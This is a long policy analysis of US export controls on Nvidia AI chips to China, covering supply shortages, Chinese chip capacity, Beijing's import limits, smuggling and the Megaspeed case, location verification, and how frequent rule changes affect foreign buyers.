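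The best evidence on a wider group of companies comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and colleagues. It studies American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls, and compares the suppliers' share prices around each announcement with the prices predicted from the movement of the whole market. The average supplier lost about 2.5 per cent of its value, or $857 million, and together the suppliers lost $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. Many stopped selling to Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and there was no sign that they replaced these customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

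The study is good evidence that controls usually cost suppliers money, and that the cost spreads beyond the banned sales. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may also have feared Chinese retaliation. Most of the controls in the study came before the AI boom, when few suppliers had other buyers waiting. Nvidia's situation in 2026 is unusual, so the study is a better guide to what would happen to it after the shortage ends.

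Some forecasts of damage from export controls have not come true. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group predicted that American firms would lose eight percentage points of the world chip market within three to five years if Washington just kept its existing restrictions. Washington tightened them, and the American share was still about half in 2024. Steinfeld's 2025 law journal article, *Chips, China and Choke Points*, warned that export controls and domestic subsidies "risk devastating the domestic U.S. chip industry". Nvidia's revenue has since more than doubled. AI spending explains most of that growth, so American firms might have done even better without the controls.

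Forecasts of lost sales can also overshoot because customers buy more of what the rules still allow. After the October 2022 rules, the toolmaker Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of sales in 2023. But Chinese factories responded by buying more machines for older types of chip, which remained legal. In the year to June 2024, China provided 42 per cent of Lam's revenue, up from about a quarter the year before. These purchases spared Lam the expected loss but also equipped Chinese factories.

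### Whether a chip sold abroad is one fewer at home

Warren and Banks's reason for putting American buyers first depends on a chip shortage, which also protects Nvidia's revenue. If factories cannot make enough chips for everyone, a chip for a Chinese customer uses parts that could have gone into a chip for an American customer.

Memory gives a rough estimate of how much computing power American buyers lose when chips are sold to China. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a B300 has 288, so the memory in two H200s would supply about one B300. Selling the two H200s to China would give it about 32,000 TPP and deprive American buyers of about 54,000. The memory for all 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China could have gone into about 430,000 B300s, or roughly 6 per cent of the computing power that Epoch expects Nvidia to produce this year. That is an upper limit, because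 it assumes that memory is the only shortage and that the memory makers could switch freely.

Writing for CSIS, Howell argued that making H200s takes no capacity from Vera Rubin, but he does not discuss Blackwell, which Nvidia still sells in large quantities. Blackwell uses the same generation of memory as the H200 and a closely related manufacturing process, so making H200s does take capacity from Blackwell. Memory makers can also shift some production from one generation to the next. Nvidia's new supply commitments come mainly from long-term memory contracts, which suggests that it fears a memory shortage most.

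The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers the first chance to buy chips. In a severe shortage, they could have claimed every chip, and the Act would have worked as a ban. If chips were plentiful, it would have done little more than delay each sale by 15 days. Even in a shortage, it might not have affected the H200 much, since an American company waiting for Vera Rubin gains little from the right to buy an older chip.

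Nvidia campaigned against the Act with White House support, and Congress left it out of the 2025 defence bill. At the December 2026 hearing, Huang said the highest-end chips should go to American companies. According to Eastland, Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Huang, who had made the remark to reporters a year earlier, said he did not recall it and did not know the bill's details. The ban in Banks's new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would apply whether or not chips were scarce.

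### How many chips China can make

The companies also claim that refusing to sell to China builds up Chinese chip makers. SMIC, the country's largest contract manufacturer, makes most of the processors for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's output depends on how many silicon wafers SMIC can process, how many chips on each wafer work, and how much memory Huawei can get.

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 910C from two processors of about 665 square millimetres each, and about 80 of these processors fit on a standard wafer. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that nearly 40 per cent were usable, about twice the share a year before. At that rate each wafer yields 32 good processors, enough for 16 chips, so a million chips a year would need about 5,200 wafers a month. At 20 per cent they would need twice as many. Outside estimates put SMIC's advanced capacity at several tens of thousands of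 wafers a month. Huawei shares that capacity with makers of phone processors and other chips, but SMIC could probably process enough wafers for a million Ascends a year.

Memory is harder to find, because each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which American export controls also cover. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, could produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 of these chips. Huawei has since designed its own memory for newer models. Epoch's forecast of 1.5 million Huawei AI chips in 2026 is much higher than SemiAnalysis's estimate would allow, even excluding the chips that need foreign memory.

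Refusing to sell H200s to China does not raise Huawei's output this year if Huawei can't make more chips, but it can raise Huawei's prices. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. At those prices, buyers will pay more for Huawei's chips too. If the shortage let Huawei charge an extra $5,000 a chip on 1.5 million chips, it would earn $7.5 billion more a year. China's third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has about $47 billion to invest over 15 years, an average of about $3 billion a year. So the loss of American competition could plausibly add more to the industry's budget than the fund does, though Huawei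 keeps many of its chips for its own cloud business.

Higher prices also attract other firms. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. Washington banned the H20 in the middle of that period, but the jump began before the ban. Cambricon also competes with Huawei for scarce factory capacity and memory, so its gain does not mean that China's total output rose by as much.

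The companies' argument should become stronger with time. Today a refused sale mainly gives Chinese firms more money and a reason to invest. Once those firms can make as many chips as their customers want, each refused Nvidia sale will also be a Huawei sale, and Huawei will improve faster because it makes more chips. How much the United States loses by refusing sales now depends on how much sooner the extra money lets Chinese firms meet that demand.

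### What Beijing lets in

All of this assumes that Chinese companies could buy American chips if Washington allowed it, but Beijing has repeatedly stopped them. In August 2025, a month after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Chinese officials began urging companies not to buy it. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had offended senior leaders. The following month, Chinese regulators told companies to stop ordering another chip that Nvidia had made for China. In January 2026, Chinese customs refused entry to the H200.

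Officials later told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them, according to a July report in The Information that CNA cites. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

Nvidia's reported sales seem too low for such a large stockpile. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China over the two quarters to October came to less than $3.5 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or other dealers may have bought them elsewhere. The stockpile figure may also be wrong, since it comes from two unnamed people. But several of Reuters' sources agree that Beijing has not approved large imports, and Jacob Feldgoise,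 a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

Beijing's policy badly weakens the claim that sales would make China depend on American chips. Beijing allows in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips still cannot match them, but steers the steadier business of running models to Chinese suppliers. Lifting the American ban would therefore take fewer customers from Huawei than the companies suggest.

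Chinese companies clearly want Nvidia's products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. That is more than Nvidia earns in a year, at the latest rate, from everything it sells outside data centres. If Beijing lets the cards in, Nvidia could keep a large Chinese business, and Chinese programmers would go on writing for its software. If Beijing blocks them, that would be strong evidence that it will limit dependence on American chips even when China's biggest companies object.

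Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* reports that Kress told CNBC about 10 per cent of Nvidia's shipments went to China, for gaming, cars and workstations. She can hardly have meant 10 per cent of revenue, since that would be $11.6 billion a quarter, and Nvidia's worldwide sales outside data centres were only $8.2 billion. She also said that Nvidia no longer ships the H200 anywhere. If Nvidia has retired the chip, Washington's permission to sell it to China will matter little once the existing stock runs out.

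### Encryption in the 1990s

Two earlier disputes show what can happen to an American industry when export controls limit its sales. The first was over encryption software, when William Reinsch ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau. He writes for CSIS that supporters of tighter controls win arguments by saying what a sale "could" lead to, since nobody can prove that the risk is zero. Opponents also argued from what might happen. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that the encryption controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years.

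For most of the 1990s, U.S. companies could freely export encryption software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours by trying values on about 250 linked computers. Foreign buyers who wanted stronger encryption had to look outside the United States. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. The Clinton administration lifted most of the limits in January 2000.

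The controls therefore failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but they did not destroy the American software industry. Foreign products existed, but American companies still made the browsers and operating systems that most of the world used, and they could add stronger encryption once the government relented. The predicted five years of losses did not occur in full. The controls did cause a lasting security problem, though. Programmers had built the weak export keys into software and left them there, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force connections to many websites to use them.

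Nvidia might find it harder to recover than the software companies did. Their foreign customers kept using American products throughout, but a Chinese lab that has switched to Huawei may not want to switch back.

### Satellites after 1999

In March 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the State Department's list of munitions, after allegations that two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. Exporters then needed a munitions licence even for sales to allies. One American component could bring a whole foreign satellite under the same rules, so European manufacturers had a reason to avoid American parts. The French company Alcatel designed a satellite without American parts, and in 2007 a Chinese rocket launched one of these satellites for a Chinese operator.

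The American share of satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to about 25 per cent in 2005, according to the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body. Export controls were only one cause. Satellite orders collapsed along with the telecoms boom, European companies had merged into stronger rivals, and a weak euro made their products cheap around 2000. In a 2014 Commerce Department survey, companies estimated that export controls had cost them between $1 billion and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012. The loss was real but modest for an industry that earned several billion dollars a year, and the companies had an interest in reporting a high figure.

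In 2012 the Defense and State departments concluded that most communications satellites could come off the munitions list without harming national security. Congress agreed to let the president take them off the list, but kept the ban on sending them to China. By then China had started selling its own satellites, launching one for Nigeria in 2007 and one for Venezuela in 2008, although Nigeria's failed after 18 months in orbit.

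The satellite makers lost business partly because Washington restricted sales to friendly countries too, and those countries could buy from Europe instead. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, since Huawei can barely supply China. American makers of chip tools are more like the satellite companies, because their Dutch and Japanese rivals can still do work in China that the Americans cannot.

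## Whether the controls can be enforced

When the US government blocks a chip sale, the American company loses the sale even if China gets the chip some other way. Keeping the chips out of China depends on officials and sellers tracking millions of them after they leave the factory, mostly in countries where American investigators have no powers of their own.

### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from a June 2025 CNAS paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They worked mainly from press reports of smuggling operations, adjusting for exaggerated claims and unreported operations. Their median estimate was that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggling would be one of China's main sources of compute if the true number were near the top of that range, but only a minor problem if it were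 near the bottom.

Epoch AI's later median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 290,000 to 1.6 million. If its estimate of China's other chips is right, smuggled chips provided between a sixth and a little over half of the compute that Chinese companies owned.

At an assumed $25,000 per H100 equivalent, the median would have cost about $16.5 billion. That is much more than the $1 billion of trade that Amodei thought could be hidden, but much less than the $100 billion he thought could not be hidden.

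H200 server prices have tripled in mainland China, which also suggests that the chips are scarce and risky to move. If anyone could import as many servers as they liked, competition would push the price down towards what they cost abroad. Beijing has caused some of the scarcity, though.

### What BIS has to work with

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security about $235 million for the 2026 financial year, up from $191 million the year before. Nvidia now takes in $235 million in revenue about every four and a half hours. The bureau has roughly 600 staff, who handle every kind of controlled export, from aircraft parts to chemicals. According to Grunewald and Fist, one officer stationed abroad covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025.

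BIS can check a buyer before a sale, when it reviews the licence application, and afterwards, by sending an officer to see the goods. A visit shows only that the chips were there that day. Until November, many important sales did not need a licence, so BIS had no application to review and often no list of where the chips had gone.

A bigger budget would help, and it would be cheap. The 25 per cent tariff on one quarter of Nvidia's licensed sales to China would have paid for all of BIS for two and a half years. BIS also has powers that cost little to use, but it has used them sparingly. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the November additions to the Entity List were the first since October 2025.

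### Prosecutions

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) says that under the Trump administration prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". In the largest case, in March 2026, they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others, but not the company, over servers worth about $2.5 billion. If the charges total $4 billion, they cover about a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

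On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over their part in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The same day, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Selling without a licence is still a crime, but a jury may find it harder to see the danger in a chip that the president is willing to let Chinese customers buy.

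BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. Suppose a smuggler buys a server abroad for $300,000 and sells it in China for $900,000. He makes $600,000 if he succeeds, but if the authorities catch him, he loses the server and pays a $600,000 fine. Smuggling is therefore profitable on average unless they catch at least two in five shipments. The 2018 export control law also allows prison sentences of up to 20 years, but these deter only people whom an American court can reach.

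The United States needs foreign police to enforce its export controls against people it cannot reach itself. Singapore does not directly enforce other countries' export rules, but in 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they lied to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million.

### The Megaspeed record

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites Bloomberg's figure that the company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023, as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business, and November 2025. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, including the server, that is about 115,000 chips, nearly as many as CNAS's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Any estimate of total smuggling therefore depends a good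 deal on whether these chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

The official account, from the joint statement and the Entity List notice, runs as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Its investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect a Megaspeed site and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
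| Afterwards | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List |

None of this is a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The notice cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips, but does not say that a diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. The joint statement announced no charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and investigations in Singapore and the United States were still open when BIS listed it, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

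The other claims about Megaspeed are allegations. At the Senate hearing, Warren said its chips were "reportedly popping up illegally" in data centres, including a project in Shanghai. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the no-sell list, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. Bloomberg's import figure runs to November 2025, five months after the listing. This is consistent with McGuire's claim but doesn't prove it, because nobody has published the monthly shipments.

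The US government took 17 months longer than Nvidia to cut Megaspeed off. Bessent said four agencies had wanted it blacklisted for months, but that "Commerce has the pen", RedState reports. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), the Commerce Department paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Prosecutors often make such requests to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed already knew it was being investigated, since agents had visited it and questioned its chief executive in June 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Lutnick may have to explain the delay to the Senate Banking Committee, which has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

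RedState, citing two people familiar with the case, reports that Singapore's authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they asked Washington for help tracing server shipments, and that they got little help.

### Whether companies police themselves better

Nvidia acted against Megaspeed before the government did. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments, which often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. He said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was keeping some boxes from Nvidia's inspectors, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

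A private list is much weaker than a public one, however. It binds only Nvidia, while the Entity List binds everyone who sells goods covered by US rules, including server makers and resellers. It also doesn't warn anyone else. Five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, and Nvidia's directory still listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner in late November 2026, Faisal reports.

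Huang also said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, the month investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes his reversal in December 2026, which he introduced with the word "regretfully". Huang said he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed in 2024 and first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*.

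Huang did not concede that the earlier statements were false. Engadget reports that when Warren pressed him, he said that, based on its investigations at the time, Nvidia did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. He also said he learned of the no-sell listing only "sometime later". Nvidia may well have found no diversion, but it had not been able to look in all the boxes, and Huang's public statements left that out. He still says Nvidia has no proof against Megaspeed.

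It is also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as the person in charge, but that Teter told them he was not, the Korea Times reports. Brian Mast, who heard from both men in private, said Nvidia probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on export controls. These changes are sensible, but Nvidia still loses revenue when it investigates a good customer and finds a problem.

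### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would reduce the need to trust paperwork. Each chip holds a secret key that is hard to copy. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time limits how far it can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and gets a valid reply 10 milliseconds later. Light in a vacuum covers 3,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest Chinese data centres would be nearly 2,000 kilometres away, on the island of Hainan, so the chip is not in one of them. Real signals are slower, so the chip is probably much closer.

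A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, since the network may be busy. The method also works badly near borders. Hong Kong is a few kilometres from Shenzhen, and timing over an ordinary network could not tell the two apart. A chip in a box cannot reply. Even when a reply shows where a chip is, it does not show who is using it.

Knowing which chips fail to reply still helps a bureau with very few people abroad choose which ones to inspect. Suppose smugglers have diverted 2 per cent of a million exported chips, and none of the diverted chips reply. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the other chips don't reply at any given time, because they are in storage or under repair. Then 69,000 chips are not replying, of which 20,000 are smuggled. An inspector who picked from all the chips at random would find one smuggled chip in 50, while one who picked only from those not replying would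 find almost one in three.

Chip makers objected in 2025 that location verification was untested and should not be compulsory. That December, Nvidia revealed that it had built its own version, now called Fleet Intelligence, which customers could choose to install and which would work first on its Blackwell chips. In November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of their chips, according to Lau and colleagues. The industry's objection was reasonable when nobody had tried the idea on a large scale, but it is hard for Nvidia to maintain now that it relies on the software to answer Congress. No outside group has published a test of how well the software performs against a customer who wants to deceive it.

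### What the Chip Security Act would require

The version of the Chip Security Act that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be, or that someone had tampered with its security features. Officials would also study whether to require stronger mechanisms later. If the defence bill keeps the 180-day deadline and the president signs it at the end of December, the requirement would begin around the end of June 2027.

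The Act's main advantage over Nvidia's present arrangement is that a seller could not waive the check for an important customer. It would also cover AMD and every other supplier, so no company would lose business by being stricter than its rivals. But it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China, and BIS would need staff to follow up on the alerts.

Nvidia has argued strongly against another idea, a "kill switch" that would let someone disable a chip remotely, saying hackers would find and use it. That objection is much weaker against a check that only reports a chip's location. But Beijing also objects to location tracking, and in July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking features in the H20. Compulsory checks could therefore reduce some lawful sales in China, though not sales of Blackwell chips, which no Chinese buyer may lawfully import anyway.

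### Renting, and the customer's customer

A Malaysian data centre that rents its chips to a company in Shanghai would pass every location check. To detect such rentals, the November rule on remote access relies on customer records that the chip seller must now get from the data centre. The seller has no contract with those customers and may never have heard of them. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants the records to cover ownership so that Chinese companies cannot avoid the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

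Huang told the Senate that Nvidia could not have known about the smuggling because the chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer". For rented chips, the November rule makes the seller responsible for finding out.

The rule may work better than it sounds, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place for weeks, and relatively few operators can offer that. Those operators want next year's chips, so the threat of losing them is serious. Oracle dropped its plan to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent in the month the rule came out, without any prosecution. The rule will work less well against small operators who have all the chips they need, or against a customer who lies convincingly about its owners. BIS also has to judge licence applications case by case with its current staff. WilmerHale notes that BIS's own announcement credits the Treasury and the National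 Security Council with writing the rule, so BIS must enforce a rule it did not mainly write.

### Whether BIS may regulate a service

BIS once advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules. It now regulates the operator through its rules on the chips. Those rules treat a change in the use of an exported item within the same foreign country as an "in-country transfer" that may need a licence. On this reading, a data centre that bought chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company has made a transfer, even though the chips have not moved.

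That argument is fairly strong for an operator that changes its customers, but weaker for one that has rented to Chinese firms since it opened, because nothing about its use has changed. WilmerHale observes that the rule requires such operators to get a licence within 90 days but does not say which existing prohibition the licence would lift. The rule also does not define the "significant" computing power that triggers this requirement, although BIS apparently means the same threshold as for new sales.

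BIS would have the most trouble punishing past rentals under its new reading of the 2023 rule. That rule did not expressly mention renting, and according to the National Law Review, BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited such services. Criminal penalties under the 2018 law require a wilful violation, and an operator that relied on the government's own advice has a good defence.

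Companies will also find it difficult to challenge the rule itself. The 2018 law exempts BIS's actions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, so a challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, or wait for a penalty and contest that. Many operators will comply rather than spend years in court while their chip supply is in doubt.

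Congress could remove much of the uncertainty. Lau and colleagues report that the revised AI Overwatch Act would ban both selling the most advanced chips to China and giving China remote access to them. That would give controls on those chips a clear basis in statute. Unless the final text goes further, control over rented H100s and H200s would still depend on BIS's interpretation of the 2018 law.

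## What changing rules do to buyers and allies

A company that builds a data centre abroad has to guess what BIS will allow years ahead, because the chips take years to pay for themselves. Since October 2022 the United States has made eight major changes to the rules on who may buy American AI chips or rent time on them, about one every six months, and Congress may soon add a ninth.

### Four years of reversals

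| Date | Change | Who had relied on the earlier rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to send the best AI chips to China | Chinese cloud companies and labs that had built their systems on Nvidia's A100 |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and extends licensing to more than 40 other countries | Chinese buyers waiting for chips that Nvidia had made to fit the 2022 rule, and buyers in the Gulf |
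| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with quantity limits for most countries | Companies in Poland, India and other friendly countries that had faced no limit |
| April 2025 | Officials tell Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Nvidia, which had designed the chip to fit the 2023 rule, and its Chinese customers |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Data-centre companies preparing to qualify for the rule's larger allowances |
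| July 2025 | The administration agrees to license the H20 again | Chinese chip makers that expected to keep Nvidia's customers |
| January 2026 | BIS allows conditional H200 sales to China | The Dutch and Japanese governments, which had restricted their own firms' sales at Washington's urging |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and requires licences for five more countries | Data centres abroad that rented to Chinese firms, and buyers in the five countries |
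| Pending in December 2026 | Congress would ban Blackwell sales to China by law and press allies over chipmaking tools | ASML and Tokyo Electron, which still service machines in China's advanced factories |

Five of the eight changes tightened the controls and three loosened them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dates the first controls to 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's chips for China. Two months later BIS changed the limits to cover the A800 and H800.

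Nvidia then designed the H20, with a total processing performance of 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 in the 2023 rule. In April 2025 officials stopped its sale without changing any published limit, by telling Nvidia in a letter that the chip now needed a licence. BIS calls this an "is informed" notice, and WilmerHale notes that the November 2026 rule also lets BIS use such notices against sales to particular data centres.

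### How the Diffusion Rule ended

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025 and with the rest from 15 January 2026. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster says American companies and allied governments had protested against the rule, and that BIS had not worked out its replacement.

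The announcement pleased most buyers but left the law unclear. The Diffusion Rule had replaced an older list of countries that needed licences with a worldwide licence requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, companies could not be sure which of the older restrictions still applied. BIS did not formally repeal the rule and restore the list until November 2026, 18 months later. The National Law Review criticises BIS for dropping the rule before it had a replacement in place.

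When BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences, some members of the administration disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Before the confirmation, careful sellers probably refused some lawful orders, while less careful ones could claim that the law was unclear.

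The November rule also abolished the validated status that let vetted data centres buy more chips, according to Holland & Knight. Any company that had improved its security to earn this status lost the reward BIS had offered.

### Why buyers discount a promise

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the general problem in a 1977 paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one for a government to announce but no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on it. Patents were one of their examples. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage invention. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it, so the government is tempted to break its promise. Inventors who expect this will invent less.

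A government selling access to chips faces the same temptation. Before a foreign company has chosen its hardware, Washington gains by promising a steady supply. After the company has built its data centre and written its software for Nvidia chips, it can't easily switch, and Washington can gain by adding conditions or trading the company's supply for something else. Even if officials made the promise sincerely and have a good reason to break it, such as new evidence of smuggling, the buyer still loses its supply.

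A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or damaging for whoever made it. Patents are credible mostly because courts enforce them and because a government that cancelled them would get fewer inventions later. Foreign chip buyers have no similar court to protect them, so they have to judge for themselves the risk that the rules will change.

Suppose a company in Thailand wants to build a data centre that will need American chips, spare parts and replacements for five years. It estimates a 20 per cent chance each year that Washington will interrupt the supply. Its chance of five uninterrupted years is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, and it can expect an average of 2.7 years before the first interruption or the end of the project. The 20 per cent is an assumption, but a reasonable one for Thailand, which has faced one enforced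 change in the four years since the controls began, while Chinese buyers have faced several.

The company also has to consider what else it could buy. Suppose the American system is worth 10 to it if nothing interrupts the supply and 3 if something does, while a weaker system that Washington cannot cut off is worth 7. With a 33 per cent chance of no interruption, the American system is worth about 5.3, so the company picks the weaker one. It would choose the American system only if it thought the yearly risk of interruption was below about 11 per cent.

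Few buyers have an alternative worth 7, though, while Huawei is so short of chips. If the alternative is worth only 4, the company should buy American unless the yearly risk is above 32 per cent. The United States will therefore probably lose few customers to unstable rules now, but more as other suppliers improve.

The example overstates the damage in one way, because an interruption may only mean waiting some weeks for a licence, and installed chips normally keep working. But the November rule can also apply to installed chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

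### How buyers have responded

In February 2025, four weeks after BIS published the Diffusion Rule, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The timing alone doesn't show that the fund was a response to the rule, because the EU had already decided in 2024 to open its supercomputers to AI companies, and European leaders were also worried about tariffs and their dependence on American cloud companies. Europe's plans protect it from American cloud companies much more than from American export controls, because the gigafactories would still need mostly American chips. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and a project to design European processors has a budget of only €240 million.

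India has spread its orders among suppliers. Its government offers researchers and start-ups subsidised time on more than 38,000 chips, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google models. This protects India if one company runs short of chips, but all four companies are American, so a single BIS decision could affect every order. Indian ministers have promised a home-grown AI chip within a few years, but India has also joined Pax Silica, which suggests it thinks close ties with Washington will protect it better for now.

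In December 2023 the chief executive of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, told the *Financial Times* that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. The UAE's later bargain with Trump has brought it more chips than most countries could get, but the country is still exposed to changes in US rules. AI chips going there still need licences, except in transactions among companies that the US Bureau of Industry and Security has approved in advance.

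Malaysia came closest to publicly switching suppliers. In May 2025, six days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, deputy minister Teo Nie Ching said Malaysia would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and the trade ministry described the plan as a private company's project. That July the government began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. In November 2026, the week before BIS issued the remote-access rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

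The new disclosures could help Malaysian companies get licences. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that BIS considers a government's cooperation in its review. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules. But Malaysia had already required permits for 16 months when BIS put it on the list, so its officials may be unsure how much cooperation is enough.

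Singapore, which had prosecuted alleged chip smugglers and joined Pax Silica, has the same reason to wonder. Its companies can partly avoid the licence requirement by renting computing power from American cloud companies, which are exempt. That would suit Washington but leave Singapore with less control over its own computing. Some Singaporean developers have hedged by using Chinese models. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, based a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions. The switch is little evidence of a move away from American chips, since Qwen runs well on Nvidia's.

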